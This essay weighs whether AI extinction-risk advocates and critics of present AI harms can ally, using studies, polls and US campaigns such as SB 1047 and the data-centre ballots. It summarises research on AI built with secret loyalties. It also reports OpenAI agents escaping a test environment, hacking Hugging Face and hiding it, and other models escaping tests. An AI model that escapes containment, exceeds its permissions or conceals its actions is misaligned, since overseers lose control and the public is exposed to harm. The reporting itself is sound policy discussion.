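In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen without a hostile machine or a sudden collapse. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot function without people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can withhold their cooperation.

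AI could remove this dependence step by step. Once AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human decisions loses customers to one that does not. States face the same pressure from rival states. As wages shrink, people have less to spend and pay less tax, so companies and governments have less reason to care what they want. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Companies enriched by automation can then spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. Eventually, people might be unable to secure even land, energy and food.

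This connects unions and safety advocates more directly than Kasirzadeh's scenario does. Job loss, one of the most familiar present harms, becomes an early stage of existential risk, and a union that defends human roles also defends human influence. The catastrophe could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

The account supports the second premise's emphasis on competition, but it fits poorly with blaming a few powerful culprits, because nobody has to plan a seizure of power. Kind and cautious executives would face the same competitive pressure as greedy ones, and power might pass to the AI systems instead of their owners. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution despite its wealth. Today's AI companies could lose control in the same way.

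If the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, it creates a new danger, because those people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues still recommend such taxes, along with required human oversight and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps and say nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

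Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out organised resistance. In their accounts, each change makes the next worse, and almost nothing counteracts them. He points to English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters who have bargained for limits on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

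Jedlička's examples show that resistance is likely, but not that it succeeds. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to organise in its defence. Kulveit and colleagues had also considered revolt, and feared that AI-run security forces would prevent it. Still, a broad coalition is an example of the pushback that Jedlička finds missing from the scenarios, and they cannot show that organising is futile if they barely include it.

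### Seizure of power by a small group

Researchers have studied the case of a company with an obedient superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises a report in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties. Such a system would appear to serve the law and the public while working for a small group. An entire AI workforce could be derived from a few compromised systems and would inherit their loyalty. Government officials or foreign adversaries might attempt this, but the three researchers see the greatest risk in the leaders of AI projects, especially once they have replaced their staff with AI that is loyal to them.

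Past coups needed soldiers who would follow orders and officials who would keep the government running. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that automated armies and bureaucracies would remove that need. It also describes an economic route to dominance, in which accelerating growth turns a small lead into a large one. If economies double every eight years, a country one year ahead of another on the same path stays about 9% larger. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes eight years, the next four, then two, then one. On a smooth curve of this kind, the country one year ahead starts out about 7% larger, and after 14 years it is twice the follower's size. It could then use its advantage to make its position permanent.

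Of the three ideas, this one fits the common-cause argument best. It treats unaccountable company leaders as an existential danger in their own right, and anyone who objects to a few billionaires' power over the economy can follow the reasoning without accepting that machines will have goals of their own. It still requires a belief in very capable AI, which many critics of present harms regard as hype. It also leaves out most of what those critics campaign about, such as biased hiring programs and chatbots that harm children, because these do little to help anyone seize a country. A president or a general could also use loyal AI to seize power, so moving control from companies to the state might only change who could do it.

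### Whether checking the companies would make people safer

Even if corporate power contributes to both dangers, the wrong check on it could increase one of them. If a court split a leading AI company in two, each new company might have a smaller lead over its rivals and less time for testing.

Some safety advocates put great weight on careful companies keeping a lead over their rivals. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin criticises a strategy that the writer Scott Alexander calls "plan C" and wants to keep open as an option. Under this plan, the best-intentioned companies would advance as fast as they can, use their lead to make the technology safer, and release it at the last possible moment before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin argues that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering plan, because in both a small group decides that it is good and races ahead of everyone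 else. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, describe the wider debate over whether to persuade developers to stop or to keep the most responsible ones in front. Advocates of stopping fit easily into an alliance against corporate power, but advocates of keeping responsible developers in front rely on a favoured company's power as part of their safety plan.

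Corporate power can be checked without adding competitors. Sirota's example is liability law, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause. It can apply to every developer in a country, as can compulsory testing or a halt. Such laws would not cover foreign developers unless their own governments agreed to similar ones.

Strict rules may also concentrate power in the state. To enforce a halt, a government needs to know who owns advanced chips and what they are doing with them. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, a criticism of the case for regulation, the lawyer Byrne (2026) says that some proponents of regulation are demanding total state control, and he finds no evidence that such control is the correct response. He writes that one could as easily argue for forcing Anthropic to publish its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. That suggestion shows a conflict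 within the common-cause argument, because publishing the weights would end the company's exclusive control of the model but would also prevent anyone from withdrawing it if it proved dangerous.

Few of the rules that governments are considering amount to "total state control", and the power to stop a company from training a superintelligence does not give an inspector the power to use one. The objection has more force against rules that let a few licensed developers continue, since those rules would protect the licensed companies from competition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats neither concentration nor wide distribution as automatically safe, and argues that the outcome depends on whether people can hold decision-makers to account and contest their decisions. Campaigners who want to take power from AI companies therefore need to say who would receive it and who could overrule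 the recipients.

The argument is least persuasive to people who think existential risk is very small. They may want to correct faults such as discrimination and job losses without opposing an industry they consider useful. One reader of Futerman's essay compared AI companies to wind farms, which harm some wildlife but may still be worth building. Futerman had argued that even unintelligent AI could cause an existential catastrophe if armed forces connected it to their nuclear weapons. The reader answered that this called for a narrow measure aimed at nuclear command. Futerman replied that he was addressing people who already thought the risks too high, for whatever reason. This narrows the argument considerably. It can unite people who already want to restrain the companies, but it gives nobody else a reason to join them.

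The size of the risk has the opposite effect on safety advocates. Hauser (2026) argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* that people who really believe in catastrophe should compromise somewhat on their preferred policies to prevent it. If they think extinction is likely, they should be willing to support a tax or labour law they dislike in return for a partner's help in winning a halt. But the size of the risk gives them no reason to support a measure they dislike if it neither reduces the risk nor wins them such help.

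## Whether attention to extinction draws attention from present harms

People who think existential risk is very small may also refuse an alliance because they expect talk of extinction to damage their own cause. Critics of present AI harms made this complaint throughout 2023, and it returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objected that most predictions by people in the industry had been wrong. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argued that overstating AI's abilities encourages its use in war and health care before it is ready.

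Critics who call extinction a distraction may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of extinction lowers public concern about present harms | People who hear about extinction care less about present harms than people who do not | Their concern stays the same or rises |
| It takes money and legislative time from present harms | Funders, agencies or legislatures drop work on present harms when they take up extinction | Work on both grows, or the new resources come from outside AI |
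| It advertises the industry's products | Investors spend more because of the warnings, and companies promote them | Companies resist the warnings, and investors respond to the products themselves |

Evidence that extinction warnings influence one group doesn't show that they influence another. A warning might attract investors without changing what the public cares about, and a legislature might neglect discrimination even when most voters worry about it.

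### Public concern

Experiments have tested only the effect on public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with a few opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

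Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each is within ten years, and how serious each would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should give present harms lower ratings than those who read nothing. The table shows the difference between these two groups. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses in the study. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

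| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
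| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and in the first experiment they also raised concern about present harms. One result, from the second experiment, supports the critics. People who had read about extinction judged present harms to be 0.42 points less serious, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not replicate this result. Hoes and Gilardi's figures for that experiment imply a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 points is unlikely, at least among Americans.

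A few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of news coverage. After a year of news stories about extinction, even the group that read nothing had probably heard the idea by 2024. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while a donor or a newspaper editor has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank the risks and to sign a petition, but their test of distraction uses the ratings. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, treats the distraction claim as disproved, which goes well beyond what the experiments tested.

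Experts have not become preoccupied with extinction either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each chose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). An even spread would have given each risk 12.5%. The list mixes the concerns of both camps, although the five-year limit may have led some experts to leave out dangers they expect later.

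On this evidence, hearing about extinction probably does not make people care less about present harms, at least in the short run.

### Criti-hype and the advertising claim

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such a critic accepts a company's inflated account of its product but presents the product as alarming instead of wonderful. The company still benefits, because the audience comes to believe that the product is immensely powerful. Neither the critic nor the company has to intend this.

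Bender and Hanna (2025), in *The AI Con*, combine the advertising claim with the other two. They describe "p(doom)", the probability that someone assigns to AI destroying humanity, as "a ruse" that makes developers look powerful and keeps the public from noticing daily harms. They open with a meeting in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, asked his guests for their p(doom). The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna contrast this with the cases of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, two Black residents of Detroit. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023 after facial recognition software wrongly matched them to suspects.

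These cases are good evidence of the harm but poor evidence that attention to extinction distracts from it. Both arrests came before the open letter of March 2023 brought extinction into the news. Schumer's meeting was the eighth in a series, and earlier ones had dealt with jobs, elections and privacy.

Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, applied Vinsel's idea to Coxon's resignation in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He does not doubt the sincerity of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. But he argues that a machine that could destroy humanity also sounds like one that deserves enormous investment, and that insiders can use the danger to justify building it before someone less careful does.

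Seymour also has to show that the danger is unreal, since an accurate warning is not hype. He argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and that believers mistake a pattern in its behaviour for a motive. Even if he is right about motives, this is limited reassurance, because a guided missile can reach its target without an inner life.

The next day the same magazine published the opposite view. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, grants that suspicion is reasonable after the booms in cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and after many failed prophecies of doom, but argues that past false alarms do not prove there is no danger, and that people should check the evidence rather than guess at motives. Many of the people asking for precautions are academics, regulators and whistleblowers with no product to sell. Phillips's examples include Andrew Bailey,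 the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of a risk to the banking system. That risk is far short of extinction, but Phillips argues only that AI could be much more dangerous than the sceptics allow.

Phillips also describes how, shortly before Coxon's resignation, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents left a closed test environment and reached the internet against explicit instructions. They hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had escaped from tests. Such reports make it harder to dismiss every warning as a sales technique, even if the companies gain from appearing powerful.

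Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider whether warnings about extinction increased investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading, but they find no evidence that the talk caused the growth. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success would have excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. They add that more investment would not necessarily draw attention from present harms, because some of the money could go towards fixing them. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the answer, but readers can check the argument about timing for themselves.

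The critics have a better case in the industry's earlier history, when warnings of catastrophe helped create one of the companies now racing to build more powerful AI. Seymour recounts that OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of a catastrophe, as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought.

Some companies have resisted warnings about extinction, which they would have little reason to do if such warnings reliably sold AI. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, wanted full attention on current problems and expressed scepticism about futuristic predictions. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups promoted a wave of online attacks on people who warned about AI after Coxon's resignation, though it acknowledges that well-funded groups also spread the warnings. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders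 and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI research until the country had a strict safety regime. If the warnings led to such a ban, companies would lose their most ambitious product in exchange for the publicity.

The claim that extinction warnings are advertising is true of some warnings by some companies, but it doesn't explain why people in general warn about extinction. Safety advocates accept the narrower claim, since the November 2026 statement accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors. Both camps can distrust an executive who warns that a technology is terribly dangerous while raising money to build it.

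### Money and legislative time

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), give the fullest account of how attention to extinction might take resources from other problems. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and funders have to set priorities. People also copy one another's choice of what to worry about, so attention tends to concentrate on one problem. Asteroids could end civilisation, but the world spends little on deflecting them because a strike is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. Richards and colleagues want society to treat rogue superintelligence in much the same way, doing some research but not making it a global priority. One of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, which counts against the view that the industry as a whole promotes talk of extinction.

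Their argument shows that time spent on extinction is taken from other issues, but not that it is taken from present harms. A senator who spends an afternoon on superintelligence might otherwise have spent it on algorithmic discrimination, or on an unrelated issue such as farm subsidies. Alarm about one danger may also lead legislators to look at AI more generally. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that talk of superintelligence can draw policymakers' attention to safety, though they fear it could backfire.

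The months after the open letter were an early test. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, whose research had exposed bias in facial analysis software, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference.

Funding for critics of present harms also increased. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to Timnit Gebru's research institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Prominent critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker also gained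 Twitter followers faster while extinction was in the news.

The results from Google searches were less consistent. From January 2022 to late 2023, with general interest in AI held constant, more searches about existential risk were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League but fewer about copyright. Both associations were fairly small, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and some other influence may explain them.

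Environmental campaigns are a loose parallel. Rich countries had made progress against air pollution before they took up climate change, and air pollution still kills many people in poorer countries. That history leaves open whether climate campaigns took support from campaigns against air pollution.

This evidence cannot show what would have happened without talk of extinction. ChatGPT had raised interest in everything to do with AI, and foundations take months to decide on a grant, so funding for present harms might otherwise have grown even faster. But the figures make a sudden collapse in support for that work very unlikely. The data-centre votes of November 2026 also showed that three more years of talk about extinction had not stopped voters from acting on local harms.

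Britain provides better evidence for the critics. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other national and international processes were better suited to present harms. According to Phillips, the country's AI Security Institute has since moved from ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. Phillips sees this as a sign that officials outside the industry take the dangers seriously, but it is also the kind of shift the critics fear. Talk of extinction may not have caused it, however, since governments have other reasons to worry about cyberattacks, which are already happening.

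*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence that attention to extinction does not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open its effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

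Brauner and Chan, who helped to construct the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures for it, replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present and future dangers have common causes. They name two. Developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend, and competition rewards companies for releasing systems before checking them properly. For example, one health system meant to give care to the patients who needed it most, but its software measured need by past spending and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. A more powerful AI system with the same kind of flaw could do far more damage. Brauner and Chan propose independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public control over computing power and more money for safety research.

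If legislators adopted these measures, the same hour of work could address both extinction and discrimination. But an auditor with a fixed budget would still have to choose between the two, and the critics doubt that they would get an equal say. *‘The AI Con’ should be required reading on AI fears* (Hughey, 2025) quotes a passage in which Bender and Hanna warn that people who allied with safety advocates would have to keep defending "the very validity of the issues" they work on. That effort would take time and money from their cause.

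Of the three claims, the one about resources is the strongest, though only for particular institutions with a fixed budget or agenda. Even there, whether a shift counts as a distraction depends on the size of the danger. If a health ministry moves staff from an old disease to a new epidemic, few people object as long as the epidemic is real. Similarly, present-harm critics and safety advocates could agree on how much an institution had shifted toward extinction risk and still disagree about whether the shift was a mistake, because they disagree about how large that risk is.

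### Whether present harms crowd out extinction

Safety advocates could make the reverse complaint, that attention to present harms lowers concern about extinction. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate harms, so their data could be used to test this, but their article reports effects only for the extinction headlines. It also shows that participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones. That may simply be how they judged the odds, and it does not mean that one concern had displaced the other.

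The evidence that present harms draw attention from extinction is as weak as the evidence for the reverse. Safety advocates do have some grounds for complaint. Much of what Congress considered in 2023 concerned deepfakes, privacy and work, even though the extinction statement had appeared in May. Searches about existential risk fell back after that spring, while searches about algorithmic bias kept rising. But interest in a news story can fade without another topic displacing it. Nobody had written a bill on superintelligence, so a bill against deepfakes may not have taken time from one.

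Companies can also use concern about present harms for their own purposes. A developer that wants to avoid limits on its most powerful models can ask regulators to concentrate on fake images and biased results, which it may be able to reduce without slowing down. Clegg's appeal for attention to current problems would have suited such a company, whatever his own reasons for making it. The benefit to companies is not an argument against reducing bias, just as Anthropic's share sale is not an argument against preventing extinction.

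Safety advocates' efforts to reach a wider audience may draw more attention away from extinction than critics focused on present harms do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. Public concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. A safety group that follows this evidence will talk more about those subjects and less about extinction, and may therefore draw attention away from its own cause.

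## Whether either side can win without the other

Some safety advocates are willing to talk less about extinction because they think they cannot win alone against AI companies, which have money and easy access to legislators. Few people will march or change their vote over extinction, but many will over jobs, children and electricity bills, so safety advocates need partners with members and votes. On this view, present-harm critics need partners too, because many of them lack money and technical standing. The two groups could pass laws strong enough to restrain the companies only by working together.

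This argument depends on claims about politics, so it works even if the two dangers are unrelated. Campaigns since 2024 have partly tested those claims.

### Money and access

AI developers and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups before the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of this went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a federal law that would preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

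Opponents of regulation had less than the $180 million, because that total includes donations from Anthropic. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit behind Public First, a network that supports stronger safeguards. In the end, the safety and populist committees outspent the industry committees. But a coalition that relied on Public First would be relying on Anthropic, one of the companies it wants to restrain.

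The industry's money also achieved little. In a June primary for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered.

These defeats are limited evidence of what money can do, because the industry's committees mostly stayed out of close races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, says only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

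Access is harder to measure. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024), the lawyer Zachary Arnold and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, both at Georgetown University, judged that lobbyists had pulled ahead of the people asking for regulation. They pointed out that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills and passed almost none. Chuck Schumer's series of Senate meetings on AI had produced a document with few concrete proposals apart from more investment in the technology.

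### Crowds and public concern

The claim that extinction risk does not draw crowds has better support. In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race took place outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the turnout between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. A month earlier PauseAI had held its largest protest so far, in London, with about 300 people. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition that stopped a planned data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The figures are not directly comparable, because signing a petition takes less effort than marching, but London has nine million people and PauseAI still drew far fewer.

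The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries about AI in 2025. Respondents were most concerned about AI replacing human relationships, followed by job loss. Existential risk ranked last in every demographic group, according to Transformer.

People do not always act on what worries them most. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, published an experiment in which 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Safety advocates who chose partners based on opinion polls might therefore approach the wrong groups. Residents worried about a local data centre may be more active allies than the larger number of people uneasy about chatbots replacing friends.

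Low concern about extinction also doesn't imply opposition to safety laws. In an October 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. The policy writer Anton Leicht told Transformer that this broad, vague support is one of the safety movement's two main assets, along with the credibility of its experts. He fears that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

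ControlAI, a small British group, offers some evidence that a campaign can make progress without a mass following. By warning members of Parliament about extinction, it persuaded more than 100 of them to publicly endorse AI safety measures. But the British government's planned AI bill has stalled.

### What each side would gain

Arnold and Toner accused both camps of "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists" by attacking each other. They noted that the industry did not distinguish between the two groups of critics. A manifesto popular among Silicon Valley investors listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together as "The Enemy". They wanted the two camps to campaign for measures that each could support for its own reasons, such as independent audits and clear liability for harm. That requires only a single-purpose alliance. They said experience showed that unlikely allies can have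 great influence in Washington, but they gave no example.

Alex McCoy, who works with left-wing groups for the advocacy organisation Humans First, wants safety advocates to commit further. He expects Congress to legislate on AI whatever safety advocates do, and thinks the organised groups that take part will decide what the law contains. He told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's power "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He thinks the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, which he calls symptoms of unaccountable corporate power.

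John Sherman, a former television producer who now leads the AI Risk Network, still considers extinction his main concern. He calls other grievances "side roads" that lead to it, and wants safety advocates to seek out worried parents and people who live near data centres. Those neighbours may be less enthusiastic if they learn that he sees their campaign as a route to his own.

Sherman's own career shows why some experts are nervous about popular anger. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement but parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

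McCoy and Sherman mostly explain what safety advocates would gain from a coalition. Present-harm critics could gain money, technical credibility and a sense of urgency, but how much each would help depends on the group.

Gage found that AI ethics groups spent nothing on the 2026 elections, so a richer partner could give them influence over candidates that they now lack. Unions need such a partner less because the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors already help fund Guardrails Alliance, one of the populist committees, alongside employees of AI companies.

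Legislators may suspect that a union exaggerates a system's faults to protect its members' jobs. An engineer who has built such systems is harder to dismiss, especially on testing or audits. But many disputes about present harms depend on other kinds of knowledge, and knowing how an AI might deceive its developers does not help settle them. At a panel described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), for example, the Democratic campaign adviser Andrew Mamo mentioned possible rules on AI-related layoffs and admitted that it is hard to tell when automation has caused a job loss.

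If AI could become uncontrollable within a few years, legislators have a reason to act now. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, told the same panel that there was no time to regulate issues one by one. He wanted product-liability rules and a federal agency that evaluates AI systems before companies deploy them. Those measures could also help someone turned down for a job by a faulty program. But urgency can also work against present-harm critics if legislators decide to deal with catastrophe first and everything else later.

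Safety advocates seem to need the large present-harm groups more than those groups need them. A teachers' union already has members, money and a popular cause, so it can ask for a lot in return for its help, such as a promise that its partners will oppose any bill without protections for workers. A small institute that studies algorithmic bias has less to bargain with.

### California's SB 1047

The closest thing to a test of a joint campaign for a strong law was the 2024 campaign for SB 1047 in California. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules and caused serious harm.

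Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California usually means helping to draft it and lobbying for it. They were Encode Justice and the political arms of the Center for AI Safety and of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power. The sponsors coordinated closely and already combined the two sets of concerns. The wider support was less closely coordinated. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in September, after both houses had passed the bill. The National Organization for Women also wrote, and more than 100 entertainers signed a letter.

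OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models according to their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Present-harm critics often ask for that attention to how people use AI. A bill that covered such uses might have answered his objection, but it would also have affected many more companies and probably provoked more opposition. He had also publicly worried about harming an industry important to the state's economy, so his stated reasons may not have been the decisive ones.

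Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had gone to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to sign two laws that limit the use of digital copies of performers. The union had campaigned for both and had enough influence to win them, but its late support could not save SB 1047, its partners' bill. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two laws cost AI developers far less than SB 1047 would have.

The veto shows that a broad list of supporters is not sufficient. It does not show that joint campaigns fail, since the bill's supporters won large majorities in the legislature and lost to one official. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Two of the three sponsors of SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it. The new law dropped the earlier bill's audits and its liability for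 catastrophic harm, and these concessions probably did more to change the result than adding partners did.

### The 99 to 1 vote

Opponents of the AI industry had a much clearer success in Washington in July 2025. In May the House of Representatives had passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the provision.

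The opposition was unusually wide:

- Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, signed a letter against the ban.
- So did 260 state legislators, and later 17 Republican governors.
- The progressive group Demand Progress organised a letter from more than 100 organisations, including unions and civil rights groups.
- Child-safety groups, musicians and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon objected separately.
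- Safety-minded groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, lobbied against it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in the *New York Times*.

Many of these people coordinated within their own groups, and some across groups, but no single body led the campaign or spoke for all of it. They also did not need to share a view of AI. The governors were defending their states' powers, and the musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against imitating their voices. Extinction had little part in the public argument.

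The final vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the ban, only four Republicans had to join them. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, first negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate. She abandoned that version about a day later, after child-safety groups and conservatives complained that its exceptions were too weak, and moved to delete the ban entirely. Once the ban was certain to fail, other senators had no reason to defend it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

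Safety advocates benefited greatly from this vote, because a ban could have prevented California from enforcing SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk enacted three months later. Arguments about children and musicians thus protected that law. But stopping a measure is easier than passing one, because the opponents only had to agree to delete a provision, while supporters of a new law have to agree on its text. The companies could also try again, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

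### Data centres on the ballot

By early 2026 more than 800 local groups in 49 states were organising against data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, sorted the 41 local measures of 3 November, 40 of which went against the developers, by type:

| Result | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved | Full ban on data centres | 5 |
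| | Partial ban | 12 |
| | Six-month halt to development | 3 |
| | Zoning rules | 2 |
| | Requirement for a local vote on large projects | 2 |
| | Financial guarantees from developers | 1 |
| | Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Voters rejected | Non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| | Rezoning or other permission for particular sites | 5 |
| | Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 |
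| Voters rejected | Review of large developments, including data centres (the industry's one win) | 1 |

Nine of the 40 results have no legal force, and about half of all the contests were in Ohio, so the total exaggerates how much of the country took part. Still, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the panel in Mills that Democratic and Republican areas voted much alike.

Arguments about extinction played little part in these campaigns. Residents complained about bills and water, and the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard people in focus groups call the data centres "soulless" and say that "nobody actually works" there. Some also wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance.

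Present-harm campaigners can therefore win local fights without safety advocates. Their victories may also slow the development of powerful AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term halts could affect about 45% of planned data-centre expansion in the United States. But a town can only decide what companies build there. It cannot require them to test a model, and they may build the same data centre elsewhere.

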